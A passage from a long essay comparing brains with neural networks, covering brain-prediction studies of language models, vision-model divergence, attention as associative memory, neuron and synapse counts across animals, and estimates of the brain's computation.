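In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. In the first, volunteers read short passages in an fMRI scanner, nine in one experiment and six in another, with some taking part in both. In the second, five people read single sentences while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded the activity. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL had the best score, and on the passages it reached 100% of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. Schrimpf's group took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's architecture is brain-like even before training.

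In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of prediction itself. They first asked 50 people to guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. The guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that people guessed correctly more often also tended to get higher probabilities from GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79.

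The group then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with a total of 1,339 electrodes on their brains, without asking them to guess anything. The vector for a word predicted brain activity best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's guess was wrong, activity before the word fitted the guess, and activity afterwards fitted the word the speaker said.

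We would expect this effect if listeners constantly predict the next word, but it could also arise because words in a story are related to their neighbours, so a response to earlier words contains clues about the next one. Goldstein and colleagues still found the effect after removing the information that came from the previous word, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because words further back are related to the next one too. They also say that brains and language models process words by different internal mechanisms, even if they share some principles.

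### Sentence length and word position

Schrimpf's perfect score looks much less impressive after a reanalysis of the same recordings. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that earlier studies had shuffled all the sentences before setting some aside for testing, so a typical passage had sentences in both the training and test sets. This is a flaw because blood oxygen changes slowly, which makes scans taken one after another look alike. A map can therefore predict the third sentence's scan from those of the second and fourth without using any information about language.

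To measure the effect, the group built a dummy model with no information about the text. It assigned similar codes to moments close together in one passage and unrelated codes to different passages. With shuffled sentences, it beat GPT2-XL in both passage experiments, and on the stories it scored over 100 times higher.

Feghhi's group then kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test data. The number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for nearly everything the untrained model had predicted. A network with random weights can supply both. Its position signals, though random, are the same for every sentence in a given position. Its units also have a positive average output, so summing their activity over all the tokens gives a larger total for longer sentences.

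The trained model did better, but simple features accounted for most of its score too. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's predictive success that each set of features could reproduce.

| Features | First passage experiment (9 people) | Second passage experiment (6 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| The above, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
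| The above, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's success. On the stories, GPT2-XL's predictions were no better than chance.

The fixed word vectors show that brains and models are alike in treating related words in related ways. But a fixed vector is the same in every sentence, so it doesn't include the attention computations that connect "it" to "violin". Very little of the score seems to come from the computations that distinguish a transformer from a table of fixed word vectors. Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse recordings with many hours of data per person, and they warn that context might matter more in those.

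### Tests with better controls

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) addressed this criticism in *From Language to Cognition*. They used five sets of recordings, including the three from 2021, and set aside whole topics or stories for testing. On the passages, this halved the scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more, to about half the trained models' scores. Scores also fell sharply when the models received random tokens instead of the text, as expected if the match depends on language.

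The group's results for SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights, show how much scores depend on the recordings. The last column gives the model's normalised scores after 4 trillion tokens of training.

| Task | People | Noise ceiling (correlation) | Normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading short passages (fMRI) | 9 and 6 | 0.086 and 0.144 | 1.05 |
| Reading eight-word sentences (electrodes) | 5 | 0.222 | 0.82 |
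| Reading 1,000 separate six-word sentences (fMRI) | 5 | 0.559 | 0.63 |
| Listening to eight stories (fMRI) | 5 | 0.178 | 0.13 |
| Listening to two other stories (fMRI) | 5 | 0.181 | 0.05 |

The highest normalised score comes from the recordings with the lowest ceilings. A model that scores 100% on passages with a ceiling correlation of 0.144 explains only about 2% of the variation in the signal, which is the square of that correlation. Other people's brain recordings can't explain the rest either.

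The six-word sentences are the best reply to Feghhi's criticism. They all have the same number of words, and each volunteer saw them in a different random order, so neither length nor position in a passage can explain a score of 0.63, although word meanings still might.

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the score of untrained models to their ability to combine information from several words, because attention and position signals raised the score most. But position signals would also raise the score if much of what these models predict is position, as Feghhi's group found. The result is therefore weak evidence that transformers are brain-like before training.

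*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the differences in how well each layer predicted this activity did not follow how surprising the words were or how much each layer compresses its information. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* questions whether a model's success at predicting brain activity means that the brain is predicting words. Training on prediction could be a good way to find features useful for many purposes, and the brain might have found the same features some other way.

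The match between brains and transformers is modest. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes it as "at least some correspondence" and says that it isn't one-to-one.

### Language areas and reasoning

Most of these studies concern the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. People with damage confined to these regions can lose much of their language and still do mathematics and reason about causes. If the human advantage is in figuring out unfamiliar problems, as Byrnes believes, studies of the language network may miss it.

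AlKhamissi and colleagues' work on training also suggests this. They tested eight Pythia models, each saved at many stages of training. The match with the brain's language network started to rise after about 128 million tokens and peaked between 2 and 8 billion, then levelled off or declined until training ended at about 300 billion. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar path, but scores on tests of reasoning and world knowledge kept rising long after the match stopped improving.

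Reasoning might make a model more like some other part of the brain. *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network* (Duan, Wang and Cai, 2026) proposes that different regions match a model at different stages of its training. AlKhamissi's group says the public recordings can't test this well for the regions that handle reasoning, because reading simple passages doesn't reliably engage those regions.

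### The order of processing

The strongest evidence for a shared computation comes from timing. A transformer processes each word in a series of layers, and the brain processes it over several hundred milliseconds. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, asked whether the two go through similar stages in the same order. They used recordings of the weak magnetic fields around the heads of three people as each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. These recordings can track much faster changes in brain activity than fMRI can.

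The group predicted the model's activity from the brain's, the reverse of the usual direction. For each of nine layers spread through a model, they found the moment after the start of a word when the match was best. Deeper layers matched the brain later. Averaged over nine models, layer depth and timing had a correlation of 0.99. Untrained models didn't show this order. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports a similar match between the layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 and the timing of activity in Broca's area.

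The 0.99 measures only whether the stages come in the same order, not how much of the brain's activity the model captures. The match seems to depend on processing language from past to future, as a listener has to. Raugel's group found a much weaker order in BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that also build up from single words but can use later words. This counts against the explanation that the order is unavoidable because any system has to recognise a word before it can combine it with others.

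Longer context also strengthened the match in order. Llama 3.2 showed no significant match when it received one word at a time, but the correlation rose to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. This is hard to explain with a fixed list of word meanings, so it is some evidence that the models combine words in a brain-like sequence.

The effect of size is less clear. In the Pythia family, Raugel and colleagues found that the correlation between layer depth and the timing of brain responses rose from 0.44 with 14 million weights to 0.96 with 12 billion. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models from the same family and found that bigger ones were no better at predicting brain activity when they used the same number of units from each. The two studies measured different things, but together they give no reason to expect a transformer with as many weights as the brain has synapses to work more like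 a brain.

### More accurate vision models, less like the brain

Vision research has a longer record of such comparisons. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps monkeys and people recognise things. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better. This suggested that engineers could learn how the brain sees by building better networks.

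That trend has now reversed, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). Networks improved as models of monkey neurons until they could correctly classify about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have tended to explain less. In a second set of monkey recordings, a network from 2023 matched the neurons only as well as a much less accurate one from 2019, even though the newer network classified images better than people do.

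A third comparison suggests why. Linsley's group asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, then worked out which pixels most influenced each network's decision. The match between the two again rose as networks became more accurate, then fell. The most accurate networks relied more on clues such as background texture, which people mostly ignore.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language when they compared how hard each word was for models to predict with how long 180 people took to read it. The match got worse as the models became better than people at predicting text.

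These findings count against the idea that brains and networks will all come to see or read in the same way if they become good enough at it. They don't show that artificial networks can't do it the way brains do. When Linsley's group trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, the networks became better at predicting the activity of monkey neurons, and their responses to adversarial examples became more like people's. The difference between brains and networks therefore seems to come largely from what developers train the networks to do. Among the more accurate networks, neither the architecture nor the number of weights explained which were more brain-like.

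The reversal is also a problem for the view that the brain's methods are specially powerful. Some of these networks recognise the objects in ImageNet as well as people do by using different clues, so the brain's clues aren't necessary for this task. They may still be better for recognising objects in unusual settings.

### Attention and memory in the brain

Another argument for similarity is that a simplified form of attention is mathematically the same as a model of memory that neuroscientists have studied for decades. Attention looks things up in memory by comparing a query with a set of keys and returning a mixture of the matching values.

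Suppose a network stores pairs of patterns, each with a key k and a value v, by adding up their products in a table of connections:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each entry in the table grows when one particular key neuron and one particular value neuron are active together. This is the learning rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Presenting a query q to the table gives

Mq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + …

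so each value comes back in proportion to how well its key matches the query. For example, let the key (1, 0) have the value 3 and the key (0, 1) have the value 5. The query (0.9, 0.1) then returns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. A transformer does nearly the same, but first passes the matches through an exponential, which makes the best match count for more. If it multiplied the matches in this example by ten before doing so, the result would be almost exactly 3.

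In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the full formula, including the exponential, is equivalent to one step of an updated version of a memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed how living cells could form such a memory, using an extra neuron for each stored memory. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that wrap around synapses, could do part of the calculation. In a 2025 review, Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie suggested that the hippocampus may hold keys that lead to values stored in the neocortex.

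The best-known link involves navigation. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one particular spot, while a grid cell in a neighbouring region fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens reported in 2022 that a modified transformer develops units that resemble both. The network moves around a simulated space and predicts what it will sense next. In an ordinary transformer, the position signal marks where a token comes in the text. In the modified one, the signal changes with each movement, so a step east followed by a step west returns the signal to its earlier value. The queries and keys come from this signal and the values are what the network sensed, so the network in effect retrieves what it sensed the last time it was in the same place. The group also showed that this network is closely related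 to an earlier model of the hippocampus.

This result makes it harder to argue that a brain could never implement attention, but it isn't evidence that brains do. The mathematics works with either extra neurons or astrocytes, so we can't use it to determine which proposal is right, if either is. Grid-like units aren't conclusive either. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Fiete trained thousands of other networks to keep track of their position, and found in 2022 that most learned the task without developing grid cells. The cells appeared only when the researchers made particular design choices. Better evidence would require deriving a prediction from the attention theory that other theories of memory don't make, and then confirming it in an animal.

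A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every token in its context, so its memory grows with the text. But a table of synapses has a fixed size, and memories with similar keys become harder to tell apart as it fills up. Raugel and colleagues consider the transformer's large store of past words implausible for a brain.

### Different designs with similar results

Some newer language models have a memory closer to the brain's in this respect. State-space models such as Mamba compress everything they have read into a state h of fixed size and update it with each new token x:

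hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

A determines how much of the old state carries over, and B determines what the new token adds. In Mamba, the effect of both depends on the token, so the model can keep a name and let a filler word fade. The state serves as a running memory, and the model never accesses the original text again.

Despite this difference, such models do about as well as transformers. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained both kinds with 8 billion weights on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens, and the state-space models matched or beat the transformers on many standard tasks. Raugel's group also found that Mamba and RecurrentGemma, a Google model that relies mostly on a running memory, go through their stages in the same order as the brain. These results support one of Byrnes's critics, who argues that scale matters more than clever design. If so, the brain's architecture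 may not be special either.

The designs are not equivalent, though. Waleffe's state-space models were worse than transformers at copying from their context, such as when looking up a number in a phone book given earlier in the text. Models that combined the two designs, with attention in only a small share of the layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers at predicting words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Researchers tend to abandon designs that perform badly, so the ones still in use will look similar in quality even if most possible designs are much worse.

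The stronger objection is still that all these models are trained by backpropagation to predict the next token. Their agreement suggests that architecture makes little difference once the learning rule and training signal are fixed, but it doesn't show what would happen if those changed. Byrnes and Marblestone look for the brain's advantage in those two components. An experiment that could count against their view would vary the learning rule while holding the architecture and data constant, at a scale where language models become useful.

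### Same result, different learning

The data they learn from may also explain why brains and models resemble each other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that large networks of many kinds are converging on similar representations because they all learn from the same world. Dogs and wolves have a lot in common, so any good learner will represent them as similar, however it learns. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the order they found comes from training to predict the next word or from the structure of language itself.

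If the world shapes the result this strongly, then we can learn little about the learning rule from the result. In the example of the bear that stops hearing the river, a network trained by backpropagation and one trained by prospective configuration could both eventually learn to expect the smell of fish and no sound of water. A scan at that point might show no difference between them. They would differ a lot during learning, because backpropagation temporarily damages what the network knew about the smell.

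The amount of experience differs too. AlKhamissi's models matched the language network best after 2 to 8 billion tokens, roughly 3 to 14 times Frank's upper estimate of the language a person takes in by age 20. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on about 100 million words is enough for a model to predict brain responses well, but for the passages, they used the shuffled sentences that Feghhi and colleagues criticise. Even if 100 million words are enough to predict activity in the language network, a model trained on that many still lacks many of the abilities of a child with the same exposure.

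The case that brains aren't special is therefore strongest for what the language areas compute after learning. To find out about the brain's learning rule, researchers would have to compare brains and networks while both are still learning. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest using recordings from children to see whether their brains change in the same order as a model does during training. For a sharper test, researchers could teach people a few new words, train networks on the same examples with different learning rules, and check which network's other knowledge changes the way people's does.

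## Do synapse counts predict ability among animals and people?

Synapse counts should predict differences in ability between two brains better than between a brain and a transformer. All brains consist of neurons and synapses that work in much the same way, whereas a transformer also differs from a brain in its materials, learning rule and training. If synapse counts predict ability poorly even among animals, the 100-to-1 ratio of synapses to weights is an even weaker guide to how brains and transformers compare.

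### Counts from fly to human

Researchers have counted the synapses of very few whole brains. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of a fruit fly and found 139,255 neurons and about 130 million synapses. For most larger animals we have only neuron counts. Many of these come from a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005, which dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei so that researchers can estimate the total by counting the nuclei in a few small samples.

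| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex | Synapses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | – | 130 million |
| Honeybee | 0.8–1 million | – | about 1 billion |
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million | about 1 trillion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | unknown |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion | unknown |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | unknown |
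| Pilot whale (a large dolphin) | uncertain | 3 or 37 billion | unknown |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 150 trillion (neocortex) |

The raven's cortical figure is for the pallium, the corresponding part of a bird's forebrain. The chimpanzee's cortical figure and the whale's lower figure are predictions rather than counts. The honeybee's figure of a billion synapses, which *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* also uses, is a round number. The mouse's trillion is also shaky, since a common figure for the rat is less than half a trillion, even though rats have nearly three times as many neurons.

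Synapse counts are not fully comparable across animals. Dorkenwald's group found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the fly, about 26 times the density in human neocortex. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, because one output site in a fly often contacts several receiving neurons and each link counts as a synapse.

Over the whole range, animals with more neurons can generally do more. A person has about a million times as many synapses as a fly and is clearly more capable. Animals closer together in the table are harder to compare, partly because they are good at different things. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* argues that we can't meaningfully call one species uniformly more intelligent than another.

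### Elephants, whales and ravens

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) cut half of one elephant's brain into 381 pieces and counted the cells in each. They found 97.5% of the neurons in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons, because its neurons were much larger and further apart.

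An elephant's cerebellum has 45 neurons for each one in its cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. The group suspects that many of the extra neurons help to control the trunk, which can bend almost anywhere because it has no bones or joints. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* notes that African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around objects.

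Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors conclude that people are more capable than elephants because the human cortex has more neurons. Elephants fall between baboons and great apes by this measure, which is plausible. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes them as less able than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors. But the group had earlier proposed that ability depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and an elephant has three times as many of those as a person. Because the elephant data contradicted that hypothesis, they can't also be an independent test of the narrower one.

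Better evidence for leaving out the cerebellum comes from people who never had one. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman without a cerebellum, which normally contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. She learned to walk and talk late and was unsteady on her feet, but she could hold a conversation and had a family.

Whales may contradict even the narrower hypothesis. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) sampled thin slices of pilot whale brains and reported more neocortical neurons than in any other mammal studied, including humans. They estimated over 37 billion, compared with 21 to 26 billion for people by similar methods. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* disputes such figures and cites a prediction of about 3 billion for the pilot whale, based on the brains of related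 hoofed mammals. If the higher estimate is right, people don't have the most cortical neurons, and the best-known explanation of human ability by neuron count fails.

Crows and parrots do better than their counts suggest. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens versions of tests that other researchers had given chimpanzees and orangutans. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as the apes on everything except spatial tasks. A raven's pallium has less than a sixth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex.

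Neuron density explains part of the ravens' success. Birds have small, tightly packed neurons, so a raven has about as many in its pallium as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex, though its brain weighs only about a quarter as much. That would explain a raven performing as well as a monkey. But apes have more neurons, so a raven that matches an ape must get more out of each one, unless the tests are too narrow to show what the ape can do with its additional neurons.

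Honeybees show a similar mismatch within one species. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, workers have about 810,000 neurons and drones about 1.15 million. Workers find flowers, remember routes and tell other bees where the food is, while drones do little except mate. Many of the drones' extra neurons process input from their bigger eyes, which they use to spot queens.

### Differences between people

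Nobody can count a living person's synapses, so studies of people usually measure brain volume. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and scores on intelligence tests. This means that volume predicts only about 6% of the variation in scores. Other large studies mostly find correlations between 0.2 and 0.3.

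It is unclear how much even this is related to the number of connections. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, mentions preliminary results in which rats with bigger brains did not have more neurons, and warns that a pattern across species need not apply to individuals. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, and a 1997 study counted 16% more neurons in men's neocortex, yet men and women get almost the same average scores on general intelligence tests. Herculano-Houzel also cites a study that found no significant link between brain size and ability within families, though a larger study in 2019 did find one among siblings.

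Surgery can change the count much more. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain, which takes away up to half the synapses in the neocortex. In 2004, Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had this operation. Of the 53 whose IQs they could compare before and after, 34 changed by less than 15 points. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues found that people with a single hemisphere averaged over 80% correct on tests of recognising words and faces, though people with two hemispheres did better.

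Disease had often damaged these patients' hemispheres before surgeons removed them, and many of the children already had low scores. The operation also causes lasting impairments, usually a weak hand on the opposite side and the loss of half the field of view. But a child who loses the left hemisphere can often still learn to speak with the right, while an adult usually loses most of their language. Both have a similar number of synapses left, so the difference must come from how much the remaining hemisphere can still reorganise.

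### A scaled-up primate brain

Human brains used to look exceptional because they are several times larger than expected for a mammal with a body of our size. That ratio is a poor guide to ability, however. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchins have a higher ratio than gorillas, but gorillas do better on tests. Herculano-Houzel instead asked how a brain's mass M grows with its number of neurons N. She found

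M ∝ N^1.55 in rodents, and M ∝ N^1.06 in primates.

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier (10^1.55 ≈ 35), because its neurons are also bigger. For primates, the same increase in neurons makes the brain only about 11 times heavier. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

The human brain is the largest primate brain, but in how it scales it is an ordinary one. The primate formula predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of its size, close to the 86 billion that researchers counted. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, fewer than the predicted 25 billion, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows every other scaling rule found for primates so far.

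The main limit of this evidence is that the counting method dissolves the tissue, which destroys the wiring. The count would be the same whether or not human neurons connect or learn differently from a monkey's. The proportions of different areas within the cortex could also have changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. But *A Brain for Speech* concludes from recent evidence that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-level areas.

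### One evolutionary argument, two conclusions

Jacob Cannell, who compared the brain's language areas with language models, thinks that scale explains nearly all of the human advantage. In his view, all mammal brains share the same core architecture, primate brains have settings that let them grow efficiently, and human brains add nothing significant except size. He also believes that AI researchers found most of the necessary ingredients decades ago, and that current models mainly lack components for planning.

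Byrnes uses the same evolutionary evidence to support his claim that one simple, undiscovered algorithm in the cortex produces most of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor only six or seven million years ago, which left little time to evolve a lot of complicated new machinery.

These accounts of evolution are compatible. Mice, chimpanzees and people could all run the same cortical algorithm, with size accounting for most of the difference between them. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether backpropagation in a transformer is roughly as good as that algorithm. Comparing primates can't settle this, because no primate learns the way a transformer does.

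Comparing a machine with a small mammal might show whether brains have better learning algorithms. A mouse has no more synapses than Mistral Large 4 has weights, so synapse count can't explain any advantage the mouse has. Researchers could give an artificial network a simulated body, about as much experience as a young mouse gets and no more connections than a mouse has, then test both on new tasks. The network should learn about as quickly as the mouse if Cannell is right, and much more slowly if Byrnes is right. The newborn chick experiments were a small version of this test, limited to recognising a single object, and found no clear gap.

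One of Cannell's critics suggests that scale could also change what a brain learns. A larger brain has room for more sophisticated procedures, such as a general method for adding numbers instead of a list of memorised sums. If so, people could have the same learning rule as other primates and still think in ways that monkeys can't.

### Genes that only people have

Some of the few genetic differences between people and chimpanzees affect the cortex. Among living species, only humans have the gene *ARHGAP11B*, which makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply more. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues added it to marmoset fetuses, whose normally smooth cortex grew larger and began to fold. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of another stretch of DNA did much to enlarge the brains of monkeys, apes and especially humans. That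 is still a hypothesis, but it and the marmoset result both fit Cannell's view because they involve making more neurons.

Other changes affect the synapses themselves. Humans have *SRGAP2C*, a partial copy of the gene *SRGAP2* that interferes with the original. In mice, it makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with the human gene had more connections between areas of cortex and were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Having more synapses per neuron is still a matter of scale, but slower maturation is a different kind of change because it could give experience more time to shape the connections.

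One experiment is harder for Cannell to explain. In 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human cells into the brains of newborn mice, where they developed into human glia, cells that surround and support neurons. As adults, the mice strengthened their synapses more readily and learned several tasks faster. Cannell said he wouldn't have predicted this. He suggested that human glia may raise the learning rate, the η in the formula for training a network, while using more energy. That would improve a setting of the same learning rule rather than change the rule, but counting synapses would not reveal the advantage.

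### Language and culture

Cannell attributes the difference in ability between apes and people mostly to culture. An ape has one lifetime of experience to learn from, but language lets people draw on what many generations have learned. People had brains of about the modern size at least 200,000 years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, so people gained most of their current abilities without any increase in synapses.

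For example, literate people develop an area of cortex that specialises in recognising words, according to Antikythera's *Generality*, a book chapter on intelligence. Most people couldn't read until a few generations ago, so evolution had no time to build this area. Instead, an ordinary piece of cortex learns to recognise words.

Experiments on young children also suggest that culture matters. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues studied 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, using the tests that Pika's group later adapted for ravens. The children had about twice as many neurons in the cortex as the chimpanzees. They were far better at learning from other people, but no better at most tasks involving space, quantities and causes.

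But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes with access to it gain much less. Around 1950, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home, and she learned to say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the problem, but apes have never become fluent in sign language either, despite their nimble hands. Antikythera suggests that their limits lie in learning sequences or in how social they are. A larger brain could improve both, and so could changes in what a child finds rewarding. Cultural learning therefore fits both Cannell's emphasis on size and the theories in which innate rewards matter most.

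### Chess and the honeybee

The link between connections and ability breaks down completely when the comparison includes a chess program. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a program that was already much stronger than any human player. Most of its network consists of 38 layers, each with 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. That makes

38 × 590,000 ≈ 22 million

and the remaining parts bring the total to roughly 23 million. A honeybee has about 40 times as many synapses, and a person has several million times as many.

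The bee's synapses do useful work. Antikythera describes bumblebees that learned to pull a string for a sugar reward after watching others do it, and honeybees can learn to recognise pictures of human faces. Some of this may need very little circuitry. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* reports that a very simple network model can account for how bees tell certain patterns of bars apart. The bee also has to fly, navigate and stay alive, none of which AlphaZero's network can do.

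Language gives a similar result. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that transformers with about ten million weights could write coherent stories in the vocabulary of a small child. Antikythera very roughly compares such a model to a bee's brain, assuming ten or more weights for each of the bee's million neurons. By synapse count, the bee's brain is about 100 times larger than the model, yet bees cannot follow stories.

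AlphaZero does have a large advantage in computation. Its network applies each layer's weights at all 64 squares of the board, and in its matches it evaluated about 60,000 positions a second:

23 million × 64 × 60,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ multiplications per second

If each of the bee's billion synapses carried 100 signals a second, a generous estimate, the total would be 10¹¹ a second, nearly a thousand times fewer. AlphaZero also learned from 44 million games against itself, far more than any person could play. Its strength at chess comes from this practice and from searching ahead, and a count of its weights measures neither. The number of connections may still limit how many different things a network can learn to do, but we can't test that with a program that plays only board games.

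## What do brain comparisons say about AI capabilities?

Comparing brains with language models gives a different result for computation than for connections, as does comparing the honeybee with AlphaZero. Most forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick for AI rely on computation.

### How much does a brain compute?

The unit in these estimates is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any mental task a brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods.

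The method he trusts most counts signals, because a computer has to reproduce the effect of every spike that reaches a synapse. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses in the whole brain by the average number of spikes per second and by the FLOP needed for each spike that arrives:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s at the low end

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the high end

One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike only adds the synapse's strength to a running total, as in an artificial neuron. Allowing 100 FLOPs leaves room for more complicated effects. Working out when each of roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires takes another 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total, which is the same range as for the synapses. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add much. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts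 the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

One estimate of the brain's computation, around 10²¹ FLOP/s, assumes that each neuron does as much computation as the artificial network that imitates it. Beniaguev and colleagues' network has about 10 million parameters and makes a prediction every millisecond. At two operations per parameter, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for the whole brain. But the later artificial unit imitates the same cell with 8,104 parameters, which lowers the estimate to 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The thousandfold difference comes from the design of the artificial models.

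Another method scales up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming its job is to detect edges and motion. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether we compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Carlsmith points out that the retina also does things Moravec left out, such as anticipating motion. Scaling up from networks that predict the output of real retinal cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain, but he gives these figures little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

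Byrnes settles on a lower figure, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, and considers even that a very conservative upper bound. He argues for 10¹⁴ synapses, about 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike. AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses for the whole brain is closer to his synapse count than to Carlsmith's maximum.

Byrnes also thinks that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. In a December 2025 update, he compares it to emulating an old games console. The Super Nintendo generally ran at 3 megahertz, and a perfect emulator can barely keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers using emulators that were less exact but good enough. Byrnes would divide the brain estimate by a similarly large factor, perhaps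 100, though he says he can't justify the number.

### A lifetime compared with a training run

The gap between the brain and language models is even larger in the computation needed to run them than in the number of connections. Mistral Large 4 does about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it would need about 4.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at a conversational 200 words per minute. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does roughly 2,300 times more.

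Comparing the computation used for learning gives the opposite result. Thirty years are about a billion seconds, so a person of 30 has used

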